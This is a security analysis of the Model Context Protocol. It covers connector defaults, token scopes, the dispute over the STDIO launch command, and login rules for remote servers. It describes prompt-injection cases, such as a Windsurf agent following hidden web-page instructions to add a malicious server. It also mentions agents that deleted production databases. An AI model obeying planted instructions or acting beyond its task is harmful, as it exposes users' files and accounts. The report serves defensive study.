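# Third-Party Tool Connectors, Vendor Defaults and the Risk of AI Agents

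## How agents reach outside tools, and who sets the defaults

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by calling tools over several steps, with little or no human input between them. Tools are functions that do things like read a calendar, edit a file or send a payment. A model by itself only produces text, so it needs software called a connector to turn that text into an action in an outside service. Most connectors now follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. A program that offers tools under this standard is called an MCP server.

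Connectors come with default settings, which the vendor chooses and which apply unless the user changes them. A default may determine whether a server requires a login, what a credential permits, or whether an application pauses before deleting something. These defaults also apply to the user's agent.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a programmer asks the agent in a coding editor to go through the open bug reports on a project and close the duplicates. The editor is the host application, the program that contains the agent and connects it to MCP servers. For each server it runs a client, a small component that looks after that one connection, as the Model Context Protocol project explains in its architecture overview. The request then goes like this:

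1. The client asks its server for a list of tools. For each tool the server returns a name, a description in plain language, and a schema, which is a formal statement of the inputs the tool accepts.
2. The host application merges the lists from all connected servers and shows them to the model together with the programmer's request.
3. The model picks a tool, here one that lists bug reports, and fills in the inputs.
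4. The client sends the call to the server that offers the tool.
5. The server contacts the outside service and presents a token, the credential that opens the account.
6. The service checks the token and answers. The server passes the answer back, typically as text, and the host application adds it to what the model is reading.
7. The model calls another tool, perhaps the one that closes a report, or replies to the programmer.

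The model makes the choice in step 3. The current specification page, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model may find and call them based on its own reading of the situation. The programmer need not be involved between the first step and the last. A host application can pause before step 4 to ask for permission, but the protocol also works without this.

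The model relies on the tool descriptions in step 1 to decide what to call, and Padilla (2026) points out in *Exposed by Design* that it reads them as trusted context. Whoever writes a server can therefore put their own text in front of the model before any tool has run.

### Local and remote servers

A local server runs on the user's machine. The host application starts it as a program and exchanges messages with it directly, which is called the STDIO transport. The server runs under the user's identity, with access to the user's files and environment, but outside computers cannot reach it over the network. Security researchers and the protocol's maintainers disagree about whether this way of launching programs is itself a flaw.

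A remote server is a web service that typically handles many users at once. It needs a way to identify callers, but MCP makes login optional, and the maintainers are still revising the rules for servers that use login. By May 2026 the internet-scanning company Censys had identified more than 21,000 publicly accessible MCP endpoints, according to Padilla. If an endpoint's operator has not set up access control, anyone who finds the address can list its tools and call them.

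### Tokens, scopes and the reach of an agent

A token is a credential that software presents to a service, and its scope is the set of actions the service will allow with it. For example, a token might allow software to read a calendar, or to both read and change it. Many tokens come from OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application limited access to an account without sharing a password. The application sends the user to the service's own login page, and the service lists the permissions the application wants. Once the user agrees, the service issues a token with that scope. Other tokens are keys that the user creates on a settings page and pastes into a configuration file.

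Either way, these are usually bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. The US National Security Agency notes in its guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) that the core specification sets no binding rules for when such tokens expire, how they rotate or how a user revokes them.

The service in step 6 receives only a token and a request, not the programmer's sentence or the agent's plan. If the programmer wanted a summary of one bug report but the token also permits deleting the project, the agent can delete the project, and the service will treat the deletion as authorised. An agent's power therefore depends on its credentials, not its task. The usual remedy is least privilege, the principle that software should hold only the permissions its task needs, but practice often falls short. The NSA guidance warns that users of GitHub's connector may grant read and write access to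 all their repositories, including private ones, when the job concerns only one.

A careful model may never misuse a broad token, and better models should make accidents rarer. But a narrow token limits what an agent can do however the model behaves, including when it misreads an instruction. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) makes a similar distinction: the model determines how prone an agent is to misbehave, and the available tools determine whether that tendency leads to harm. Its examples of simple error include agents in production that deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records.

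### Prompt injection

An agent can make a bad tool call by mistake, or because of the text that comes back in step 6. If anyone can file a bug report on a public project, a stranger could write one that tells the agent to copy a private file to a public page. This is called prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material an agent reads, and the agent follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. It works because the programmer's request and the stranger's report both reach the model as text, and models do not reliably tell the two apart.

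The programmer Simon Willison, discussing attacks on MCP connectors, argued that the weaknesses are not inherent to the protocol and that mixing tools with untrusted instructions is dangerous in itself. MCP made it easier for users to take this existing risk by connecting the same model to one tool that reads what strangers write and another that can publish or delete. An attacker who succeeds can do whatever the agent's tokens allow without stealing them.

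### How often agents hold tools that act

Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, has made the broadest attempt to measure how far agents have moved from reading to acting. The study covers 177,436 tools on 19,388 MCP servers that developers published on GitHub or Smithery, a registry of connectors, between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model sorted the tools into three kinds. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model, such as a file or an account balance. Fourteen people labelled 100 tools each and agreed with the model 81% of the time.

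Over those sixteen months, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use, measured by downloads. Stein took monthly figures from npm and PyPI, the registries from which developers install JavaScript and Python packages, and could match them to 3,854 of the servers, about one in five. Each download counted as one use of every tool on that server, so a developer who installs a browser connector and uses it only for screenshots still adds to the total for clicking and typing. The figures omit remote servers, which nobody needs to download, and the ready-made connectors inside chat applications. Stein cautions that the download figures may mostly show what developers try out rather than what runs in routine production.

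So the 65% is a share of what people install, and it does not mean that two in three tool calls change something. Only 36% of published tools are action tools. The upward trend looks more reliable than the 65% figure itself. Growth came mainly from general-purpose tools that control a web browser or a whole computer, and among connectors from registered companies the action share rose even more, from 21% to 71%. Payment tools are far less common but also grew, from 47 servers that could execute payments in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

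The study's download figures also suggest that the defaults set by registered companies matter most. Servers that Stein classed as official, because a registered company publishes them, hold only 8,469 of the tools, under 5% of the total, but account for 45 million of the 78 million downloads.

### Five parties, five settings

At least five parties can decide how a connector behaves before its user touches anything.

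| Party | Who this is | A setting it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol maintainers | The people who write the MCP specification | Whether human approval of tool calls is a requirement or a recommendation |
| Connector author | The company or individual that writes an MCP server | Whether a risky tool stops and asks for confirmation |
| Host application vendor | The maker of the coding editor or chat application | Whether a tool call waits for the user's click |
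| Service provider | The company behind the account, such as a code host or database host | How narrow a token it is willing to issue |
| User or employer | The person giving the task, or an administrator acting for a whole staff | Which connectors are on, and with whose account |

The maintainers recommend human approval of tool calls but do not require it. In technical standards, "MUST" marks a requirement, and "SHOULD" marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for good reason. The first version of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2024), stated that there "SHOULD" always be a human in the loop who can deny a tool call, and the July 2026 version keeps the sentence. The project's documentation, which the NSA guidance quotes, gives the reason that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level." That is correct, since no message format can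 prove that a person clicked a button. But it doesn't fully explain the choice, because the same Model Context Protocol page uses "MUST" for other duties that the protocol cannot verify, such as the duty of servers to validate all tool inputs. The maintainers could have required approval in the same way, but chose to leave it to the makers of applications.

*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined the code of 1,723 host applications on GitHub and found that only 37.2% hold a tool call until the user approves it. Far more keep some log of what happened (90.8%) or let the user switch servers or tools on and off (77.2%). NextChat, for example, records the model's call and passes it straight to the server, while ChatMCP first shows a dialog box that the user has to answer. The sample consists of public repositories with at least ten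 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, and counts each application once however many people run it. The share of users who see an approval prompt could therefore be much higher or lower than 37.2%.

Connector authors used to have little say over approval, but that has begun to change. Under the July 2026 specification, a server can respond to a call by requesting more input. The client then collects the input and resends the call with it attached. In the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), Supabase's head of product said this would let the database company's tools check with the user before running a query that would delete data. In November, Smith (2026) reported in *MCP Servers Now Carry Their Own Playbooks* that Anthropic's newest MCP features let connector authors require human approval before risky actions. With the July mechanism alone, an author can't ensure that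 a person is consulted, because the server receives only the answer and relies on the host application to ask the question.

Service providers decide which tokens exist. The specification lets a server list only the tools that the caller's scopes permit, which helps if the provider offers narrow permissions. If a provider issues only full-access tokens, a connector author can still leave out the dangerous tools, but any other program that finds the token can use it with full access.

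Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* describes how an employer's administrator can authorise a connector once and staff inherit access through their existing groups. The connector already works when an employee first logs in, which saves a lot of trouble but also means the employee has no occasion to read a list of permissions.

These roles overlap. Supabase runs a database service and also writes the connector to it, and Anthropic sells host applications and employs people who maintain the protocol. A gap can also have several possible fixes. If an agent deletes data without asking, the connector or the host application could have required confirmation, or the service could have issued a token that doesn't allow deletion.

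### Who decides what MCP contains

David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created MCP at Anthropic. The launch announcement, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, presented it as a way to avoid duplicated work, because every new data source had previously needed its own custom integration. Anthropic supplied the first servers, for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and a few other systems. At first, its desktop application supported only local servers.

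Competitors adopted the standard within months. OpenAI added MCP to its toolkit for building agents in March 2025 and promised it for ChatGPT's desktop application, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic’s MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025). Neowin's *Google announces support for Anthropic's MCP standard for Gemini models and SDK* reported that Google then announced plans to support it in its Gemini models. By July 2026 developers were downloading the main MCP software kits nearly half a billion times a month.

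On 9 December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block co-founded the fund. Its governing board decides on budgets, members and new projects, but the MCP project keeps full control of its technical direction. The announcement, Model Context Protocol (2025), says that "little changes" for the protocol itself.

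A small group of named people controls the text under rules that date from July 2025. The project's governance page, Model Context Protocol, lists two Lead Maintainers, Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, and six Core Maintainers. Delimarsky, who also works at Anthropic, became a Lead Maintainer in April 2026. Seats belong to individuals, and no company has a reserved place. But the Lead Maintainers appoint and remove the Core Maintainers and can veto any decision. Only they may propose changes to the governance rules, and those changes need the approval of two-thirds of the Core Maintainers and of the Linux Foundation's project company.

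Anyone may formally propose a change to the specification, and the Core Maintainers meet every two weeks to discuss and vote on proposals. Changing the "SHOULD" on human approval to a "MUST" would require a proposal, a favourable vote, and no veto from either Lead Maintainer. Vendors would then still have to build the approval prompt into their applications. The charter of the Model Context Protocol project's security group leaves advice on configuring a particular product securely to that product's documentation.

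## MCP's local launch command: a flaw or expected behaviour?

The official MCP software kits start a local server over the STDIO transport by running whatever command the configuration names, without checking what the command does. In *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* (April 2026), the software-security company OX Security described this as a critical vulnerability at the core of MCP. Anthropic had already told the company that the transport is supposed to work this way. OX Security and Anthropic agree about what the code does but disagree about who is responsible for stopping a stranger from choosing the command.

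### How the host application starts a server

A user adds a local server by writing an entry in a configuration file or filling in a form. The entry contains a command, which is the name of a program, and arguments, which are the extra words that go with it. A typical entry has Python as the command and the name of a script as the argument. Then:

1. The host application hands the entry to the software kit, a library that the MCP project publishes so that developers don't have to write the protocol code themselves.
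2. The kit asks the operating system to run the command, normally with the same privileges as the host application.
3. The kit sends the new program an opening message and waits for a reply in MCP's format.
4. If the right reply comes, the host application connects and asks for the list of tools. Otherwise it reports an error.

In the technical part of its research, OX Security showed that the kit runs a command even if it has nothing to do with MCP, and returns an error only afterwards. If the command deletes a folder, the folder is gone by the time the user reads that the connection failed. The kit can't check first whether a program is an MCP server, because the program has to be running before it can answer. However, the kit could refuse some commands outright.

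None of this matters much when the user wrote the entry. A programmer who can edit the configuration on a laptop can also open a terminal and type the same command, so the kit doesn't let them do anything new. STDIO even has a security advantage over a network connection. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends it for local servers because it limits access to the client that started the server, while other programs on the machine may be able to reach a server that listens on a network port.

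The launch command becomes dangerous when someone else can influence the configuration entry. Penligent, a security vendor, notes that local developer tools have launched other programs for decades. It sees the risk in products that let a user, a network request, a model or a marketplace determine which program is launched. The clearest case is a shared web platform. The form for adding a server looks the same as it would on a laptop, but the command runs on the platform's machine, and anyone may be filling in the form.

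### How outsiders got to choose the command

OX's research began with GPT Researcher, an open-source agent for online research. Its interface let users add their own STDIO server, and ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* recounts how the researchers found that any operating-system command entered there ran on the machine hosting the tool. They first suspected an adapter from LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, then traced the behaviour to MCP's official kit. They later found similar problems in many other products, which OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* sorts into four families.

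In the simplest type of attack, an outsider can reach the configuration form. LangFlow, IBM's open-source tool for building AI workflows, accepts STDIO entries in its settings and gives a session token to any visitor, so an attacker needs no account. Bisheng requires a login but lets anyone register. Keeping a tool off the public internet does not always prevent an attack. If someone running GPT Researcher on their own computer opens a malicious web page, the page can trigger a command on that computer.

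In a related group of products, the developers had seen the danger and restricted which commands the form would accept. OX bypassed the restrictions in two of them, Flowise and Upsonic.

Letta and DocsGPT had a less visible problem. Letta is a platform for building agents with long-term memory, and its form offered only remote connections. But OX Security read the source code and found that the server would also accept an STDIO entry. The researchers clicked the button for testing a connection, altered the outgoing request, and ran a command on Letta's production servers. OX labels the similar DocsGPT attack "MITM" (man-in-the-middle), a term that usually means intercepting someone else's traffic, though here the attacker only has to edit their own request.

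The remaining family uses prompt injection against coding editors. In OX's demonstration, a user of the Windsurf editor copies a harmless-looking prompt from the attacker's website. When Windsurf fetches the site, it receives different content with hidden instructions. The agent follows them and adds a server to the MCP configuration file, and Windsurf immediately runs the command in that entry without asking the user.

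OX Security overstates this attack on Windsurf and Cursor by calling it "zero-click". The Windsurf user still has to visit the site and copy the prompt, and OX acknowledges on the same page that Windsurf was the only editor where the attack needed no approval. Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini-CLI and GitHub Copilot all required at least one click before changing the file. According to the OX Security advisory, though, a user could click without knowing what the change contained.

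### Six platforms, and estimates in the millions

OX's strongest evidence is that it ran commands on six live platforms with paying customers, including Letta, and reproduced the problem in individual products. OX reports its own tests and names no customer who lost data or money to a real attacker. Letta and DocsGPT had fixed their hosted services by the time of the advisory.

The headline figures of 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances are much larger. *Ox Security Report*, a summary on the security blog flyingpenguin, breaks the downloads down into 73 million of MCP's Python kit, 57 million of LiteLLM and 22 million of FastMCP. LiteLLM is a gateway through which companies reach many AI models, and FastMCP is a library for writing MCP servers. The blog says both depend on the official kit, so a single installation can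 add to the total twice. Automated build systems also download the same package repeatedly. Most importantly, a download shows only that a computer has the code, which is harmless where only the owner writes the entries. The 150 million therefore doesn't measure how many people are at risk, though it is a fair measure of how widely a change to the kits would spread.

The server figures also need care. OX counted 7,374 servers through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, but its upper estimate is 200,000, about 27 times as many. Flyingpenguin wrote that the researchers "took over thousands of public servers", whereas OX itself claims to have run commands on six platforms. A public address also doesn't prove that a stranger can reach the configuration form. The 915 LangFlow instances that OX found on Shodan are more worrying than most, because LangFlow lets visitors in without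 a login unless the operator has added another barrier.

### The CVE numbers

A CVE is a public identifier for one vulnerability, and security tools use it to find affected software. OX listed ten CVEs on its main page and two more, for LangBot and Flowise, in its advisory. In the table, "Reported" means OX had told the vendor but listed no fix.

| Product | CVE | How an outsider could set the command | Status on OX's main page |
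|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Researcher | CVE-2025-65720 | Open form, or a malicious web page | Reported |
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-30623 | Form behind a login | Patched |
| Agent Zero | CVE-2026-30624 | Open form | Reported |
| Fay | CVE-2026-30618 | Open form | Reported |
| Bisheng | CVE-2026-33224 | Form behind a login that anyone can create | Patched |
| Langchain-Chatchat | CVE-2026-30617 | Open management page | Reported |
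| Jaaz | CVE-2026-30616 | Network request | Reported |
| LangBot | CVE-2026-54449 | Form behind a login | Not listed |
| Upsonic | CVE-2026-30625 | Arguments of a permitted program | Warning added |
| Flowise | CVE-2026-40933 | Arguments of a permitted program | Not listed |
| Windsurf | CVE-2026-30615 | Prompt injection | Reported |
| DocsGPT | CVE-2026-26015 | Altered network request | Patched |

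OX Security's main page lists CVE-2026-33224 for both Bisheng and Jaaz. This looks like a copying error, because OX's advisory lists CVE-2026-30616 for Jaaz, as does the official record reproduced in *CVE-2026-30616* (2026) by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The record rates the flaw 7.3 out of 10, or "high", while OX calls it critical. For Agent Zero, *CVE-2026-30624 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database (NVD), matches OX's description.

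The LiteLLM records are harder to use. MITRE reserved the number for its record *CVE-2026-30623* (2026) on 4 March 2026 but published the record only on 15 July, three months after OX went public. The description mentions LiteLLM version 1.18.10 but no fixed version. A second record, NVD's *CVE-2026-42271 Detail*, covers two functions for testing an MCP server before saving it, and gives the affected range as 1.74.2 up to, but not including, 1.83.7. An administrator who found only the first record would not learn which version to install.

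The severity score is also odd: INCIBE's *CVE-2026-30623* (2026) lists it as 9.8 out of 10, although an attacker needed a valid LiteLLM key. In *Security Update*, LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), stress that people without a key could not use the flaw, and direct users to the fixed releases. The patch also restricts the affected functions to administrators.

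OX Security's advisory gave no CVE for LangFlow or Letta. A company that scans its systems for CVE numbers could therefore have missed the LangFlow flaw that OX reported, even though it needed no login and OX listed every version as affected.

### From the first report to the present policy

Most of the correspondence took place in the first months of 2026:

- **7 January:** OX contacts Anthropic.
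- **11 January:** OX reports the LangFlow flaw to its maintainers and then tries repeatedly to reach them.
- **After the January report:** Anthropic updates the MCP security policy with a caution about STDIO.
- **18 March:** LangFlow's maintainers acknowledge the report directly for the first time.
- **15 April:** OX publishes its findings. It had told Anthropic of its plan, and Anthropic raised no objection.

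OX addressed its demands to Anthropic, although the company had by then given MCP to the Linux Foundation's fund.

Flyingpenguin complained that Anthropic had made "a documentation change", not a code change. It quotes the new text as advising that MCP adapters, particularly STDIO ones, "should be used with caution". ITPro adds that the update made developers responsible for securing their code. The warning is brief, and a developer who reads only "caution" has to work out what could go wrong.

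The current wording of Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* is more specific. It refers to a list of intentional behaviours that the maintainers do not accept as vulnerabilities, and summarises one of the most common: attacks between the two programs at either end of an STDIO connection. The maintainers explain that a malicious server can already run any code because the user has started it. The software development kit (SDK) does not protect the client and server from each other. Operators who want to run a server with fewer privileges have to enforce that themselves, since "The SDK's stdio transport is not a sandbox" (a closed-off environment that limits what a program can access).

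Under this policy, a report that one program can merely crash or stall the other counts as an ordinary bug. A report remains a security matter if an attacker can reach the faulty kit code over a remote connection or escape from a sandbox. These rules are clearer than the earlier caution, but they deal with two programs that are already running. In OX's cases, a third party picks the program before the two connect, and the policy's summary has no rule for that.

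The maintainers' best-practice guidance covers part of this gap by listing malicious startup commands as a threat to local servers. If a host application offers one-click installation of local servers, it "MUST" show the user the exact command in full, mark it as potentially dangerous and wait for explicit approval. Sandboxing the server is only recommended ("SHOULD"). A separate entry covers web tools that start servers through a helper program, because an attacker who takes over the web page can then run commands on the machine. Even in that entry, the maintainers say STDIO "itself is not inherently vulnerable".

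### Whose job is it to check the command?

Anthropic told OX that running the command is "an explicit part of how stdio MCP servers work" and that the design "does represent a secure default", according to flyingpenguin. LangChain replied that application authors have to check input from untrusted sources. FastMCP replied that its library starts a program by design, as set out in the MCP specification.

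This view has a good technical basis. Every major programming language has a function that runs other programs, and when a website feeds a visitor's text into that function, security researchers blame the website. The kit receives only the text of a command, which looks the same whether the laptop's owner or a stranger on the internet supplied it, and only the application's developer knows where it came from.

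Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* reports a similar comparison by ARMO, another security company. ARMO argued that STDIO is no more dangerous than the everyday commands programmers use to download and install other people's code, and that teams should vet MCP servers as they vet any other software package. This argument works well for a programmer who chooses a server to install, but less well for LangFlow, where the operator did not choose a server and a visitor supplied the command.

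Anthropic's other argument has the same limit. In a statement that ITPro quotes, the company said the finding was not a valid vulnerability because it requires "explicit user permission for the file change". That works as a reply to the attacks on coding editors such as Claude Code, where the person who gives permission also owns the machine, but not to attacks on a web platform, where the attacker is the user and would approve the command.

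OX's case rests on how often developers make this mistake. It found the mistake in many products, and its advisory lists five further cases that other researchers had reported separately, including one in MCP Inspector, the MCP project's own debugging tool. OX also points out that nothing in the kit warns developers. They fill in the "parameters" of a "server", and those names don't suggest that the kit will run any command. OX argues that, since the kits exist in ten programming languages and tens of thousands of developers build on them, a single change at the source would protect more people than thousands of separate repairs.

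Anthropic is right that the exploitable holes are in the products, and the CVE records also name products. But a kit's default affects how many such holes appear, as OX argues. Patch Day Alert, which called ARMO's objection "technically substantive and practically irrelevant", asked whether the designer of such a default bears any responsibility for the mistakes that follow. The designer seems to bear some. But OX's headline wrongly suggests that everyone who uses MCP is open to attack. Smimite, in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, thought the research worth reading, and it prompted him to audit his own company's MCP server, but he found that the headline "frames a narrower technical finding" than a casual reader might assume.

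### Would OX's remedies work?

OX proposed four changes: a list of permitted commands, launching only from a manifest, an explicit "dangerous mode", and verification of servers in marketplaces. According to flyingpenguin, Anthropic declined all four.

Flowise and Upsonic had already tried allowlists that accepted only a few programs, such as Python and the JavaScript tools npm and npx. Flowise also removed special characters. OX Security got past both products' restrictions by putting its own command in a permitted program's arguments, which worked because some of these programs have an option that runs whatever text follows it. Upsonic responded by adding a warning, starting with version 0.72.0.

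Flyingpenguin takes the Flowise bypass as proof that developers can't carry this responsibility, since Flowise had done what Anthropic asks of them. But the bypass also counts against OX's remedy, because the same allowlist in the official kit could be bypassed in the same way. Blocking the one dangerous option would not be enough either, because Python and npx exist to run code that someone else wrote. Many MCP servers start through these programs, so an allowlist without them would block much of what users want to connect.

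OX Security also suggested a stricter version, which does work. Developers define complete entries in advance, including both command and arguments, and users can only pick from them. An attacker then has nothing to edit, provided that the server itself enforces the list and doesn't just hide the other options, as Letta's form did. However, users can't add a server the developer did not foresee. That limit is acceptable on a public web platform but not in a coding editor, where users want to connect their own tools, and the official kit has to serve both.

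Under OX's proposal, the kit would launch only what is described in a manifest, a file that declares how to start a server. This would end free-text commands in web forms, but its value depends on who can write the manifest. Windsurf's agent was able to edit the configuration file, and an agent that can edit a manifest could do the same damage. An attacker can also publish a malicious server with a valid manifest. OX had placed a test server in nine of eleven registries, and it wanted marketplaces to require manifests signed by verified developers.

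With a "dangerous mode", the kit would run freely chosen commands only if the developer had set a flag to allow them. Of the four ideas, this is the closest to a simple change of default. LangFlow's developers wanted custom commands and would presumably have set the flag, so it would not have protected LangFlow, but setting it would have been a deliberate step that a reviewer could later find in the code. OX wanted the flag for entries whose arguments can vary, but the kit cannot distinguish a command that a developer typed into the code from one that a visitor typed into a form, because both arrive as the same kind of text. It would have to require the flag from everyone, and developers might then copy it from example to example without thinking. The change would also break existing programs until their developers added the flag. Jake Moore, an adviser at the security company ESET, told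 ITPro that the refusal to patch suggests the problem "isn't easily fixable without breaking functionality".

Operators can limit the damage themselves. OX Security advises them to keep such tools off the public internet, accept only commands they have set up in advance, and run MCP services in a sandbox. Some vendors rejected OX's reports because they already used sandboxes. OX conceded that a sandbox prevents access to other users' data, though an attacker could still use the machine to mine cryptocurrency or hide the origin of other traffic. The MCP project has since put process isolation for STDIO on its security group's agenda, according to the group's charter.

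## Optional login: MCP authorization and the servers left open

In four revisions since March 2025, MCP's maintainers have added "authorization" rules for how a remote server can identify its callers, but they have never required a remote server to make callers log in.

### How a client logs in

The rules build on OAuth and involve an authorization server, the service that checks who the user is and issues tokens. The operator of the MCP server may run this service too, or rely on another company's. A login under the current rules goes like this:

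1. The client sends a request without a token. The MCP server refuses it and tells the client where to find the authorization server.
2. The client identifies itself to the authorization server, registering first if it has no ID.
3. The client opens the authorization server's page in the user's browser. The user logs in and agrees to the permissions on the page.
4. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client's return address with a short-lived code.
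5. The client exchanges the code for a token and attaches the token to every request it sends to the MCP server.

An attacker who interferes with one of these steps may get a token for someone else's account. Most changes since March 2025 make one such attack harder.

### Five versions of the specification

The first version of MCP, from November 2024, had no mandatory login rules for remote servers. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces this to MCP's origins as a tool for connecting programs on one machine. Developers who put a server online had to design their own login or do without one.

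In March 2025 the maintainers added OAuth, along with a technique called PKCE that makes the code in step 4 useless to anyone who intercepts it. The client makes up a one-time secret, sends only a value derived from it in step 3, and reveals the secret in step 5 to redeem the code. MCP clients need this protection because many are desktop programs, which have no safe place to keep a permanent password. The March version also recommended dynamic client registration, which lets a client register automatically with an authorization server it has never used.

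Zhou and colleagues describe OAuth as mandatory from the March version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) on, but the text of that version reads, "Authorization is OPTIONAL for MCP implementations." Even for remote servers with a login, following the OAuth rules is only a recommendation ("SHOULD").

The June 2025 version dealt with tokens that reach the wrong server. Suppose a user connects a calendar server and a malicious server to the same client application. If the client sends the malicious server a token that the calendar server also accepts, the attacker can open the calendar. Since June 2025 the client has had to name the server it wants a token for, a change that Model Context Protocol made "to prevent malicious servers from obtaining access tokens". The MCP server has to reject tokens meant for other servers. The June version also treated the MCP server and the authorization server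 as separate roles, so a company can use its existing login service.

In November 2025 the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol addressed tokens that permit too much by adding incremental scope consent. A server can refuse a call and specify the scope it requires, and the client then asks the user for that permission. Someone who only wants to read files does not have to agree to editing them at the start. The same version let clients find more kinds of login service automatically, which helps compatibility more than security.

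Another change in November concerned step 2. Some authorization servers that offer dynamic registration let anyone register a client with any return address. An attacker can register a client with their own return address and send a victim a link to the real login page. If the victim logs in and agrees, the code goes to the attacker. PKCE does not prevent this, because the attacker started the login and knows the secret.

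The preferred option in the November version is therefore a Client ID Metadata Document, a file that the client's developer publishes on the web. The file's address is the client's ID, and the authorization server reads the permitted return addresses from the file. An attacker can still publish such a file, but only at an address they control, so they can't easily pass as a well-known application.

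The July 2026 revision focuses on clients that use many authorization servers. A malicious authorization server can redirect the user to an honest one so that the client sends the honest server's code to the malicious one. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires a client to record which authorization server it chose. If the response names a different one, the client may not redeem the code. Clients must also store their registration credentials separately for each authorization server and may not present them to another. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that such changes make software less likely to accept an authorization from the wrong place.

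The maintainers also deprecated dynamic client registration in July. A new policy keeps deprecated features in the specification for at least twelve months, so dynamic client registration will remain available until at least July 2027.

### What the July revision leaves to developers

The July rules in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) still describe authorization as "OPTIONAL". The strict requirements, such as rejecting tokens issued for other servers, apply only if a developer chooses to add a login.

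Some protections are also only recommendations. An authorization server "SHOULD" name itself in its response. If it does not, and has not announced that it would, the client continues without the new check. The maintainers expect to change this "SHOULD" to a "MUST" in a future version.

Least privilege is also only recommended. A server should tell the client which scopes a request needs, and if it doesn't, the client asks for every scope the server publishes. The maintainers intend that list to hold only the minimum for basic use, but if a developer lists every scope, the client will ask users to approve them all.

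The revision also removes sessions, which gives developers more to do. Previously, a server could recognise a continuing exchange by its session number. Now, if a server has to remember something between calls, its developer creates a handle, a reference much like an order number, which the client passes back as an ordinary tool input. A handle does not prove who is calling, so if the server shows an order to anyone who supplies its number, one user can read another's order. A server with a login receives a token with each request, but its developer still has to write the check that the token and the handle belong to the same user.

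### How many servers are open?

Padilla, an independent security researcher, searched for public MCP servers on four days between 15 and 24 July 2026. The candidate addresses came from eleven sources, including package registries, connector directories, public records of website certificates, and search engines for internet-connected devices. A program tried to open an MCP connection to each address, and 640 different servers answered correctly over the four runs. Padilla then ran security tests on 414 of them.

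Of the 414 servers, 380 (91.8%) had no OAuth login. Across all 640 servers, Padilla counted 687 tools that run shell commands (direct instructions to the operating system) without access control. The tests also revealed 68 vulnerabilities that Padilla checked by hand and reported to the servers' maintainers.

One of those vulnerabilities was in a document-search tool that put the caller's text directly into a database query, so a caller could change what the query did. Another was in a tool for fetching web pages that would also contact addresses inside its cloud provider's network, where a server's credentials may be available. Requiring a login would let fewer people exploit such faults, but anyone with an account still could.

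The share of servers open to anyone is smaller than 91.8%, because a server without OAuth may require a key instead. Some owners may also want their servers to be public. On 21 July, the only run for which Padilla gives the figure, 106 of 464 servers (23%) let anyone call tools without a credential.

The sample isn't random either. Padilla did not test servers that answered the first contact with an authentication error. This excluded many well-protected servers and raised the share without OAuth. The 640 confirmed servers are also only about 3% of the 21,000 endpoints Censys had found in May.

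The 687 figure counts tools, and one server can offer many. Padilla identified them largely from their names, descriptions and declared inputs, and sent only harmless test commands. Padilla found 41 servers rated "critical" in the largest run and describes these as the ones with unauthenticated shell tools, so the 687 tools are probably on dozens of servers, not hundreds. Even a few dozen would be a serious finding, unless the servers are sandboxes built to run strangers' code.

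Of the 464 servers confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) no longer answered as MCP servers three days later. Padilla takes this as a sign that developers put servers online without a security review. That may be right, but laptops going offline and short-lived tests would produce the same figure. Some owners may also have added a login, which would have removed their servers from Padilla's count. Servers rated critical disappeared less often (9 of 41).

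Zhou and colleagues had earlier run a larger survey but tested each server's tools less. They took 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines, FOFA and Shodan, and confirmed 7,973 live servers. Their count included servers that required a login, so it is probably a better measure of how common logins are.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of addresses | 2 search engines | 11 sources of several kinds |
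| Confirmed servers | 7,973 | 640 |
| OAuth | 30.45% | 8.2% of the 414 tested |
| Fixed token or key | 29.00% | No figure |
| No login | 40.55% | 23% of the 464 in one run |

Padilla's sample has a smaller share of servers with OAuth but also a smaller share with no login. Excluding protected servers helps explain the first difference but not the second. Different definitions may explain part of the second, since a server can show its list of tools to anyone and still require a key to call them. Neither percentage is a reliable estimate for all MCP servers, but in both studies more than a fifth of the servers were open to anyone.

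Zhou and colleagues also examined a random sample of the open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations and did not appear to hold anything sensitive. However, one let anyone who connected query a company's customer records, which had more than 5,000 entries with names, email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses. The company had meant the server for internal use and had left out the login by mistake.

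A server's login can still be flawed. In closer tests of 119 servers with OAuth, Zhou and colleagues found at least one flaw in every server and 325 in total. On 96.6% of the servers, they found a flaw in dynamic client registration, which the maintainers deprecated in July. These servers were not typical of all OAuth servers, because the researchers chose only those that offered automatic registration, which the tests required, and left out 316 servers because of strict corporate access controls.

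### Langflow's automatic login

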